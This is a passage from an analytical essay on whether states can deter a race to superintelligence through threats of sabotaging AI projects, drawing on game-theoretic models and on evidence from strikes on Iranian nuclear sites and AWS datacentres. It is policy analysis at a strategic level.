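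Tan's algebra still allows deterrence, because a penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. In the example, leading is better than following by 10, so an expected penalty of more than 10 would make the state hold back. But the punishment would have to come before deployment, since a state with a working AGI might be able to fend it off.

### Liability, sharing and warnings

Tan's first remedy is private liability, which only the leader pays. If the leader must pay X when its AGI proves unsafe, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)X)/((1 − 2S)π). In the example where the disaster, D, is 100 for each state, a planner who cared about both states would count it twice and wait until AGI was worth 62.5. A liability of 200, or 2D, would make the leader wait until the same point. A liability of 100 would stop states from deploying AGI at an expected loss to themselves, but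 they would still ignore the harm to each other.

Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance, because nobody could collect it after an extinction. Developers who deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, whether or not a disaster followed. The deposit could then be smaller than the formula suggests, because a certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 200. Tan accepts that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

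Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies need an authority that can enforce them, and no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would match AI developers who could gain by sharing computing power or data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on safety research. If that research also made AI more capable, the scheme could make the race worse.

The other remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share has to be at least:

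**(1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)**

That share is 40 per cent if the loss from a disaster is 100 and 49 per cent if it is 1,000, so a large enough loss requires a nearly equal split. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance agreement to distribute the profits from AGI. Like other promises to share AI, it would be hard to enforce after the race, and the follower's share would have to include political independence as well as money.

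Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster, such as a trading system setting off a financial crash or a power-grid system cutting off hospitals, would do little to make governments cooperate, although many people hope it would frighten them into doing so. Tan's reason is that the disaster would mainly raise estimates of D, which cancels out. It could even speed up a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan thinks such a warning would help only if it led governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing.

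This is too pessimistic even on Tan's formulas. An accident could also lower leaders' estimate of the chance that AGI will be safe. A drop from 80 to 50 per cent would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 20. If the accident visibly frightened both governments, it could give each some reason to expect the other to wait, and when the possible disaster is very large, even a little trust is enough to make waiting the better choice.

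### The jackpot jinx

According to an objection to MAIM called the "jackpot jinx", nuclear war would be terrible for everyone, whereas superintelligence could bring anything from extinction to limitless abundance. The objection assigns an infinite payoff to the first state to reach superintelligence. The conclusion is that racing always beats restraint, that attacking a rival's project becomes tempting, and that MAIM therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

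The last claim is wrong for any finite prize (infinite payoffs cause problems for decision theory in general). John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose randomly between their options. If racing really did beat restraint whatever the rival did, the game would still have an equilibrium, but one involving racing or sabotage.

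The more defensible claim that MAIM has no peaceful equilibrium holds only for some payoffs. In the earlier example, restraint was worth 40 and an undisturbed race was worth 100. A threat of sabotage that cut the value of racing by 72 per cent reduced it to 28, so mutual restraint was an equilibrium. If an undisturbed race is worth 1,000 and restraint is still worth 40, racing is worth 280 under the same threat, and restraint fails.

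Applied to larger prizes, the earlier condition for a threat without punishment gives these results:

| Value of an undisturbed race | Value of restraint | Expected share of value that sabotage must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | More than 60% |
| 1,000 | 40 | More than 96% |
| 10,000 | 40 | More than 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | More than 60% |

The jackpot jinx is therefore a serious problem when only the winner's payoff grows. If states could develop AI slowly and share the benefits, the value of restraint would grow too, as in the last row.

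A bigger prize might also make the threat of attack more believable, since states, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, would attack a rival's project when their own survival is at stake. But even if an attack were certain, the threat would not deter the rival if the attack would destroy too little.

### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about how much one state's restraint reduces the risk of a shared disaster. If restraint does not reduce the risk at all, the threat of disaster gives the state no reason to hold back, however severe the disaster would be.

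| Model | Risk avoided by holding back if the rival also holds back | Risk avoided by holding back if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | All the added risk | None |
| Roussel and colleagues (equal states, σ = 0.1) | 12.3 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |
| Tan | Not considered | None |

In Abraham and colleagues' model too, once the rival accelerates, a side bears the shared cost whether or not it also accelerates, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. Their conclusion is more hopeful because the model also includes a cautious rival, and a side that holds back against a cautious rival avoids the whole cost.

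The 2.7 percentage points in Roussel and colleagues' model come from the cases in which a pausing state still wins. The model assumes the race stops when one state builds superintelligence, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own. If a reckless loser could still cause the disaster, pausing alone would avoid less risk, and the result would move closer to Tan's.

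Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a middle case with three AI companies. Each company takes account of only a third of the danger its own research adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if it reduces risk 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

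Most of that gap comes from the contest for the prize. Without it, the companies would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 per cent, even if each still ignored the harm to the others. Gan assumed the racing speed and the 75 per cent risk, then chose the strength of the contest to fit them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict real risks. But they suggest that a company or state can care about avoiding disaster and still race hard when coming second is worth little.

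In all these models, a better second place makes restraint easier. Tan's preemption threshold rises without limit as the follower's share approaches half. A worse second place makes restraint harder. In Tan's example, if a safe defeat means subjugation, a loss of 50 for the follower, and a disaster is a loss of 100, then following is worth −60. Leading with a worthless AGI is worth −30, so a state would deploy one just to keep its rival from winning. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

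Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues to timing. Their countries choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. But a race can stop after it has begun. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two racing firms that can each stop for good at any time. Further development adds to the risk of disaster, but no new risk arises once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to states.

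If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends before disaster becomes certain. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival had stopped. Once that month also carries more than a 3 per cent chance of disaster, a firm racing alone would want to stop. Its rival can therefore stop first, knowing that the firm will follow. In Tan's model, by contrast, the first deployment ends the game, so a state that waits never gets to see its rival wait too.

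The result depends on how much firms trust each other and how quickly they notice that a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, one possible equilibrium is that both race until disaster strikes. If each thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see before stopping itself. In Tan's view, monitoring could calm the early part of a race by showing the leader that its rival is far behind, but a laggard that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe AGI in self-defence.

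## Estimating how much sabotage would set a project back

Even in Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the leader can make it hold back. MAIM relies on sabotage for that penalty, at least on the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. How strongly the threat of sabotage deters the leader depends on how much of its project's value it expects to lose. Most of the evidence on such losses comes from attacks on nuclear sites, and since March 2026 some comes from attacks on datacentres.

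### How reliable denial has to be

Without any punishment, the earlier condition for deterrence depends on q, the chance of an attack, on d, the share of the project's value it would destroy, and on how the value of restraint, H, compares with that of racing, G:

**qd > 1 − H/G**

If restraint is worth a tenth as much as the prize, sabotage must destroy more than 90 per cent of the project's expected value for restraint to be the better choice. That threshold approaches 100 per cent if the prize grows and the value of restraint does not.

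To set the project back, the threatener has to notice it in time, decide to attack, and attack successfully. The last column of the table assumes that these three steps are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Value of restraint as a share of the prize | Expected value that sabotage must destroy | Success rate needed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | More than 60% | 84.3% |
| 10% | More than 90% | 96.5% |
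| 1% | More than 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | More than 99.9% | 99.97% |

The first step alone could fail too often. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites. It also cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025. The Chinese company built R1 with much less infrastructure than American models needed, so a count of chips and datacentres would have been a poor guide to its progress.

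Sabotage has to be more reliable when there are several projects, just as it does when there are several steps. If any one of three separate projects could win the prize, and sabotage must destroy 90 per cent of the expected value, it needs a 96.5 per cent chance of stopping each one.

One objection to MAIM amounts to setting H at zero. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who argue that halting a programme leaves a state essentially no better off than having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. If that were exactly right, even certain destruction of the project would not deter a rival, because it would have nothing to lose by trying. The objection is probably too strong, since a failed project also wastes the money spent on it, and a state that gives up superintelligence might still keep ordinary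 AI. Denial still depends heavily on what the rival may keep, because the more AI a state can have without provoking an attack, the less reliable the sabotage needs to be.

### When a delay is enough

A state that still finishes first loses little from sabotage that only slows its project. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay reduces the present value of the payoff by about 9 per cent. The delay would have to last about 24 years to reduce that value by 90 per cent.

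The loss is much larger if the delay outlasts the leader's margin, meaning the time by which it is ahead, because the leader then finishes second. As before, let A be the value of first place and B the value of second. Suppose the leader would certainly win if left alone and would certainly be attacked if it raced. If P is the chance that the delay outlasts the margin, racing is worth (1 − P)A + PB, and the threat deters when:

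**P > (A − H)/(A − B)**

A delay sure to exceed the margin therefore deters any state that prefers restraint to second place. If first place is worth 100, restraint 40 and second place nothing, P must exceed 60 per cent to deter the state. If second place is worth 20, P must exceed 75 per cent, because the state loses less by coming second.

The average delay is a poor guide to P. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and an attack could delay it by anything from 0 to 12 months, with every length equally likely. The average delay equals the lead, but the attack changes the winner only half the time, so P is 50 per cent. For P to reach 90 per cent, the maximum delay would have to be 60 months, which would make the average 30 months.

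Delay is more useful in a closer race. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. If the margin is two and a half months, in line with The Cipher Brief's later estimate, the same attack changes the winner 79 per cent of the time. That is enough in both examples above, but not if restraint is worth only 10.

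The threatener can also directly narrow the gap between the two states by stealing its rival's model. A reply defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes such theft as arguably a kind of sabotage for this reason.

Delaying a rival can change who wins only if the threatener keeps developing AI itself, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme meant to make both sides hold back. The threatener must also lose less time than it inflicts. If China delays the United States by six months and the United States does the same to China, the American lead is unchanged. MIRI reports that mutual sabotage of this kind has been common in tabletop exercises, where it slowed both sides without stopping either.

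The reasoning so far applies to threats against the leader. A state that is behind has to catch up before it can win, so even a short delay lowers its chances. The United States, which is ahead, therefore needs sabotage to cause a shorter delay than China does.

### Stuxnet and Osirak

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a precedent for covert sabotage of AI. MIRI draws the opposite lesson, because the worm probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the worm had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Some experts were sceptical, it reported, because Iran's enrichment had recovered.

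If a project's progress is proportional to its computing power, the delay from an attack equals the share of computing power lost multiplied by the time needed to replace it. An attack that removed 11 per cent of a project's computing power for a year would set it back about 40 days, which would matter only in a very close race.

AI developers might lose even less. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong, though they might not notice the damage at once. They would then lose only the work done since the last good copy, whereas Iran could not restore a broken centrifuge this way. MIRI also expects developers to detect an attack on hardware before it affects every system, because different organisations run different equipment in different places.

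Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 was far more complete. It wrecked the reactor before it started operating, and France, which had supplied it, never rebuilt it. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret instead. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger programme than outsiders had suspected, though it had not produced a bomb.

It is hard to say how many years Israel's bombing of the reactor delayed an Iraqi nuclear weapon, because nobody knows how soon Iraq would have used the reactor for weapons, or whether it would have started its large secret programme without the attack. An attack can destroy a site completely and still make the rival more determined and harder to monitor.

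The best parallel with AI may be dependence on a foreign supplier. Iraq could not replace the reactor by itself, and a country that buys its best chips abroad could also struggle to replace them. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would make any damage last longer, because the time needed to replace lost computing is one of the two parts of the rule above. But a blockade doesn't affect the chips a country already has, and a rival that expects a blockade can stockpile them.

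### Rival estimates from Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. According to Fortune (2025), the US Defense Intelligence Agency initially assessed that the strikes had collapsed the entrance to the deeply buried Fordo enrichment plant but had not destroyed its underground infrastructure. The agency thought the strikes had set Iran back only a few months, which the White House called "flat-out wrong". Al-Monitor (2025) and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* report other estimates from the same fortnight, and these differ widely.

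| Who made the estimate | When | Estimated setback |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Many years |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | Late June 2025 | Years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear watchdog | 29 June 2025 | Months until enrichment could resume |
| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | One to two years |

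The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Grossi estimated when Iran could enrich uranium again, which it could do long before it had rebuilt everything it lost. Politics probably also influenced the estimates, since the officials who had ordered or supported the strikes gave some of the longest ones.

Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gives a later, more precise figure. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards, they thought it would need about nine months to a year. By these estimates, the strikes added roughly six months, even though they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. One reason is that inspectors could not account for some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's stockpile, if enriched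 further, would be enough for ten bombs.

Another war began in February 2026, and two months later the estimate had not changed. The attacks in that war mostly hit conventional military targets, so the unchanged estimate is weak evidence about how well further strikes on nuclear sites would have worked.

The added six months are also not quite a delay, because the estimate counts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb. Almost a year after the June strikes, it was still up to a year. Iran may have gone without a bomb for longer than the figure suggests simply because it had not decided to build one. An AI company is already trying to build the next model, so the time it needed would count from the end of the attack.

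Disagreement about how much damage sabotage would do is enough to weaken a threat. Suppose a leading state thinks an attack is equally likely to delay it by three months or three years, and that only the longer delay would make it lose the race. Even if an attack is certain, the state can expect to keep half of the prize, so the threat fails if deterrence requires sabotage to destroy 90 per cent of the prize's expected value. Experts disagreed about the damage in 2025 even after the bombing, and a government deciding whether to heed a threat has to estimate the damage before any attack.

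Uncertainty can help the threatener when it needs less. If 40 per cent would be enough, even odds of a three-year delay would do.

The strikes on Iran have not settled the matter. *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say*, a November 2026 CBS News article, describes Israeli concern about how fast Iran was moving nuclear and military infrastructure underground. A new assault would begin the third round of major hostilities in about a year and a half.

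Repeated strikes can in principle turn a series of delays into something close to denial, but every strike has to work. If holding a project back takes ten attacks, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each attack to have about a 99 per cent chance of success, even as the opponent learns from every attempt.

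### Six months without a datacentre

Iran's retaliation in 2026 provided the first direct evidence about datacentres. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size. AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings and power so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the Emirati region lost two of its three zones.

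AWS's forecasts of its recovery time grew longer. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that repairs could take "at least a day" and potentially longer. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April. By the end of that month, AWS expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page that the database company MongoDB kept for its customers.

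In mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers permanently lost data. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months.

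Many customers lost far less time than the damaged data centers did. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone was damaged in March, and most had done so before the second failed in April. Their applications could keep running elsewhere while the buildings were out of use. An estimate of how long sabotage would delay an AI project therefore depends on whether the project could move its work, as these customers did, or would be tied to the damaged buildings.

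A large training run is harder to move than a bank's payment system because it needs many advanced chips at once, and other users may already occupy most of the available ones. Suppose a project divides its computing equally among three sites, loses two of them for six and a half months, and cannot replace them. By the rule above, it loses about 4.3 months, which is longer than a margin of two or three months but shorter than a margin of six.

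The assumption that a project cannot replace lost computing is doubtful if its government considers it vital. If the project uses a fifth of the country's computing and an attack destroys all of that fifth, the government can make up the loss by taking over a quarter of what remains. Some of those chips would be unsuitable or too far apart, and the transfer would take time. Still, to prevent the project from being resupplied, an attacker would have to damage a large part of the country's computing as well as the project itself. Reliable denial may therefore require large attacks on many datacentres, which denial was supposed to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues place such attacks at the top of their escalation ladder, among the broader hostilities.

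The Amazon case has other limits. The sites were commercial and in small countries close to Iran, and the attacks came during a war already under way. The outage may be better evidence about rebuilding in a war zone than about rebuilding in Texas.

### What an attack leaves behind

A trained model survives the loss of the datacentre that produced it if somebody has a copy of the weights. Similarly, the most valuable product of Iran's bombed plants was uranium, which was easy to move and which inspectors could not find. Weights are even harder to destroy because a developer can keep identical copies in many places at almost no cost. The researchers also still know which methods worked, so a second attempt may take less time than the first.

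Sabotage would probably set a rival's project back most before a dangerous model exists, while the project still needs months of training at a few large sites. After that, an attack could limit how many copies of the model the rival can run, but it could no longer return the rival to where it started.

The early stage is also when the threatening state knows least about what the project will achieve. MIRI notes that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that improvements made after training can add more abilities. A state that waits for proof may not get it until the model is finished and copied to several places.

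### Whether sabotage stops a project or slows it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest AI projects are easy to disrupt. They point to huge, exposed datacentres, lax security at most labs and a fragile supply of chips. A state could fix these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and effort from the race. They compare MAIM to the continuing American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

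Wildeford and Delaney answer that a state can rebuild a datacentre or move its training to another, and that newer training methods need less hardware in one place. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone would prevent a state from developing AI. Abecassis makes a similar case at MIRI. MIRI reported that it had not yet come across a scenario in which even unrestricted sabotage halted AI development, though it called this a limited sample.

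The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", and their opponents accept that sabotage would delay a project. They still disagree about how long the delay would be, whether the attacker could repeat the sabotage, and whether the rival would mind it enough to stop.

The Iranian case supports the sceptics on the first question, since bombing all of the country's known working enrichment plants caused a delay of only about six months. The Amazon strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja, at least for the buildings. Neither case comes close to showing that an attacker could reliably destroy 90 per cent of a project's value, which denial would require if restraint were worth only a tenth of the prize. A delay of four to six months could still deter a leader that was two or three months ahead and thought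 restraint fairly attractive. The sceptics are therefore probably right that sabotage only slows a project, but this does not show that the threat of sabotage would fail to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if sabotage wouldn't stop a project. A state that expects attacks must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If its rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, it also has a reason to choose safer ones. And if it hardens its datacentres anyway and refuses inspections, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These are real benefits, though a state that fortifies itself out of fear would look much the same from outside as one planning to dominate.

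Protection also makes later attacks less effective, so the first attack on a country's datacentres may be the most effective. The Emirates had planned a single campus of 10 square miles for one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that they are now likely to spread the project across the country, and are considering air defences and underground sites.

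How much this helps a state in a race depends on how long the protection takes to build. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacentre takes three to five times as long as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. A leader that waited for it would lose its lead even if nobody attacked, because the delay would be many times longer than that lead. It could keep racing at its exposed sites while it dug, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to see the digging and perhaps sabotage the new site before it opens. Spreading computing over many ordinary buildings might be quicker. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, could not determine how the Emirati changes would affect the project's cost or schedule.

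## Estimating the force of wider threats

If sabotage would destroy too little of a project's value to deter a rival, the threatener can try to deter it by threatening punishment as well. Suppose an undisturbed race is worth 100 to the rival and restraint is worth 10. Suppose also that sabotage is certain if the rival races, and would destroy half of the project's value. Racing would still leave the rival with 50, which is 40 more than restraint, so a punishment that is certain to follow must reduce its payoff by more than 40 to deter it.

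The punishment may be less certain than the sabotage, because a government that would readily sabotage a datacentre might hesitate to do anything worse. If the sabotage is certain and r is the chance that punishment follows, the threat deters when:

**rK > (1 − d)G − H**

The table shows how large K has to be in this example and in a second case where the undisturbed race is worth 1,000 and restraint is still worth 10.

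| Chance that punishment follows | Punishment needed if the race is worth 100 | Punishment needed if the race is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | More than 40 | More than 490 |
| 50% | More than 80 | More than 980 |
| 10% | More than 400 | More than 4,900 |
| 1% | More than 4,000 | More than 49,000 |

### Why the threats move towards war

If a government values an undisturbed race at ten years of national income, the required punishment of 40 equals four years' income. An embargo that shrank its economy by 5 per cent would take 80 years to cause that loss. Hardly any peaceful measure costs a large country so much, so a threatener soon has to consider war.

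Harsher threats are also less credible, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. If doubling a punishment halves the probability the rival assigns to it, the threat gains no force.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the writing on MAIM, lists attacks that China might make on American AI, ranging from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, through frequent assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. The most extreme is a set of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across the continental United States and set AI back by years. This would be far more effective denial than a cyberattack, but also an enormous punishment. Even the conventional strikes could start a nuclear war by mistake, since China apparently has no long-range missiles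 that the United States would know were carrying conventional warheads.

Some analysts doubt that the milder attacks would achieve much. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the three RAND analysts who wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that MAIM's basic threat is not credible because neither country can carry it out "short of the use of nuclear weapons". If that is right, the choice between denial and punishment largely disappears, because any sabotage thorough enough to deny a rival advanced AI would itself be an act of nuclear war.

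A threatener can avoid some of this escalation by offering the rival a concession in return for restraint. In the first example, a concession worth 30 to the rival raises the value of restraint from 10 to 40 and reduces the punishment needed from 40 to 10. It has the same effect as a certain punishment of 30, with less risk of war, provided the rival believes the promise.

### McNamara's standard of damage

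Nobody can observe how much a foreign government fears a punishment. During the Cold War, the United States dealt with this by choosing a level of damage that it assumed no government would accept. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted forces that could survive a Soviet surprise attack and still inflict that damage, a capability known as assured destruction. In 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 the figures had fallen to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

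McNamara's officials had calculated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who both worked at the Pentagon under McNamara, published the results in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Share of Soviet population killed | Share of Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
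| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Going from 400 warheads to 800 would have destroyed almost no additional industry. The standard reflected the point at which extra weapons stopped adding much damage, and it gave McNamara a reason to refuse the armed services' requests for more missiles. It was based much less on evidence about what Soviet leaders could bear. The Soviet Union had lost about a seventh of its population in the Second World War and kept fighting. But McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder.

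Two senior officials who served in the same governments thus disagreed by a factor of hundreds about how much damage was enough to deter. The disagreement mattered little for deterring a nuclear attack, because the larger figure was a safe overestimate. Almost nothing the Soviet Union could gain from such an attack would have been worth losing a fifth of its people.

No comparable standard exists for AI. McNamara's figures measure only the severity of a punishment, and they could serve as a rule because the gain to be weighed against it was limited. A government that expects superintelligence to decide whether it survives may see no such limit. If it thinks restraint would end in subjugation, which it values at −250, the punishment in the first example has to exceed 300 to deter it.

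Engineers could estimate the damage a megaton bomb would do to a city, but nobody knows how much of an AI project's value a given attack would destroy. The evidence from Iran and the Gulf is consistent with a wide range of estimates.

The United States and China could threaten each other with nuclear destruction to stop an AI project, but a threat to kill tens of millions of people over a datacentre is less credible than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Still, the threat could deter even if the target thought nuclear destruction unlikely. If a government valued such destruction at −10,000, a chance of just over 0.4 per cent would supply the expected punishment of 40. The threat could therefore work through the fear that a smaller clash would escalate. However, no one can reliably tell a chance of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.04 per cent, which would supply only a tenth of the punishment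 needed.

### Scoring motives and threats

Mazarr's work on deterrence considers the rival's motives as well as the damage threatened. It assesses deterrence by how strongly the potential aggressor wants to act, how clearly the defender has said what it forbids and what it will do in response, and whether the aggressor finds the threat believable and intimidating. Each factor has narrower parts. Motivation, for example, depends on how dissatisfied the aggressor is with the present situation, how much it fears that events are about to turn against it, how much it values what it would gain, and how desperate it is. Analysts assess each part using the historical record, official statements and military deployments, then judge how strong deterrence is overall.

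MIRI applies this kind of analysis to AI without assigning numbers. It rates motivation as dangerously high on both sides. China wants to use science and technology to match or overtake the United States in every field, and the United States may want AI to defend Western values against a rising China. Since neither seems likely to accept inferiority, MIRI expects the standoff to be highly unstable. It also suggests that a government might let private companies keep working towards superintelligence because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. In that case, the race would continue by default, and a threat would have to persuade the government to act against its own companies.

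Scores are useful for spotting a missing condition but poor for measuring how much punishment is enough. Suppose analysts score a rival's contentment, the clarity of the threat and its believability from 1 (bad for deterrence) to 5 (good). A contented rival facing a vague and doubtful threat might score 5, 2 and 2, while a desperate rival facing a clear and believable one might score 1, 4 and 4. Both totals are 9, but the contented rival probably has little wish to act, and the desperate one may act anyway, as Japan did in 1941. MIRI's checklist avoids this error because a threat must meet all seven conditions, so a high score on one cannot make up for failing another.

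A five-point scale also gives the same top score to punishments that differ greatly in severity. Punishments of 50 and 500 might both count as "very severe", although in the first example only the second would deter a state that thought it had a 10 per cent chance of suffering it. Historians can compare scores for past crises with what happened, though knowing the outcome may colour the scores. Scores for an AI standoff can't yet be checked this way because none has ended.

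### Multiplying probabilities

Delaney's review breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States leads and China makes the threats. The second claim covers only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. One reader of the Substack version gave different figures, with separate estimates for low-level sabotage and extreme attacks.

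| Claim | Delaney | Reader, low-level sabotage | Reader, extreme attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China fears what American superintelligence would do to it | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| If so, China attacks | 60% | 95% | 20% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| All three | 25% | 60% | 13% |

(The reader's own total for extreme attacks was 17 per cent, which does not follow from the other figures.)

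Delaney expects China to become much more aware of AI's potential but thinks its leaders may find talk of total dominance hard to take seriously. The case for attacking seems strong to Delaney, but starting an attack would be psychologically and institutionally difficult, though perhaps less so if a war over Taiwan had already begun. Delaney bases the third figure on the belief that China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that the United States would badly want to avoid a major war.

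The method's main advantage is that critics can see which step they reject. Another reader disputed the first step, arguing that Chinese technology executives could always assure the leadership that they were only a little behind. If that objection lowered Delaney's first figure from 70 to 30 per cent, the total would fall to 11 per cent.

Small differences at each step also compound. Raising all three of Delaney's estimates by 10 percentage points gives a combined estimate of 39 per cent, and lowering them by 10 points gives 15 per cent.

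Delaney describes the three claims as largely independent, but multiplying their probabilities does not require independence, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true. The forecaster does have to keep those conditions in mind when estimating it. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If China did attack, it would therefore probably have seen signs that the United States would give way. If those signs were reliable enough to raise the third probability to 80 per cent, the combined probability would be 34 per cent.

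The potency of China's threat is an expected loss, so it depends on the chance that China would attack if the United States raced, which is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent, and not on the 25 per cent. Suppose an undisturbed race is worth 100 to the United States and restraint is worth 10, so that the threat needs a potency above 90 to deter racing. At a 42 per cent chance of attack, even complete destruction of the project would give the threat a potency of only 42. If the attack destroyed half of the project's value, the accompanying punishment would have to impose a further loss of more than 164.

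American leaders might also put the chance of an attack lower than Delaney does. China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and Delaney thinks the United States could mistake a serious threat for another bluff. If American leaders put the chance at 20 per cent, the punishment would have to exceed 400. Delaney answers that China could start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. Delaney also does not think China needs an exact red line. Russia cannot be sure what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but that uncertainty still restrains it.

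On the reader's figures, the chance that China attacks falls from about 86 per cent for low-level sabotage to 18 per cent for extreme attacks. An extreme attack therefore has to be almost five times as damaging to the United States as low-level sabotage to be an equally strong threat. Some of the attacks Delaney lists would easily be that damaging, so the harsher threat could still be stronger, as long as the American government also put the chance of an extreme attack at 18 per cent.

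### What war games can add

In a war game, different people play the two sides and respond to each other, so a forecaster doesn't have to imagine how each side would respond.

Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, is among the oldest games about an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people at a table with cards and dice, playing government leaders and company executives. In the game, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action against whoever is ahead. The organisers' published lessons come from three senior facilitators looking back on 43 games, so they depend partly on what the facilitators noticed and remembered.

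Individual players can make a large difference to how a game goes. One session had five players, who ran the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. The person playing China had played before and opened with costly secret moves. If China's conduct surprised the others, the reason may have been the player's experience rather than China's position.

The AI 2027 exercises are named after a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI advances rapidly to superintelligence. In these exercises and another that MIRI calls Superintelligence Rising, MIRI saw sabotage slow both sides without stopping either. About 25 earlier tabletop exercises had helped shape the AI 2027 scenario. If later players behave as the scenario describes, that only weakly confirms it, because they start from its assumptions about how fast AI advances and what AI can do.

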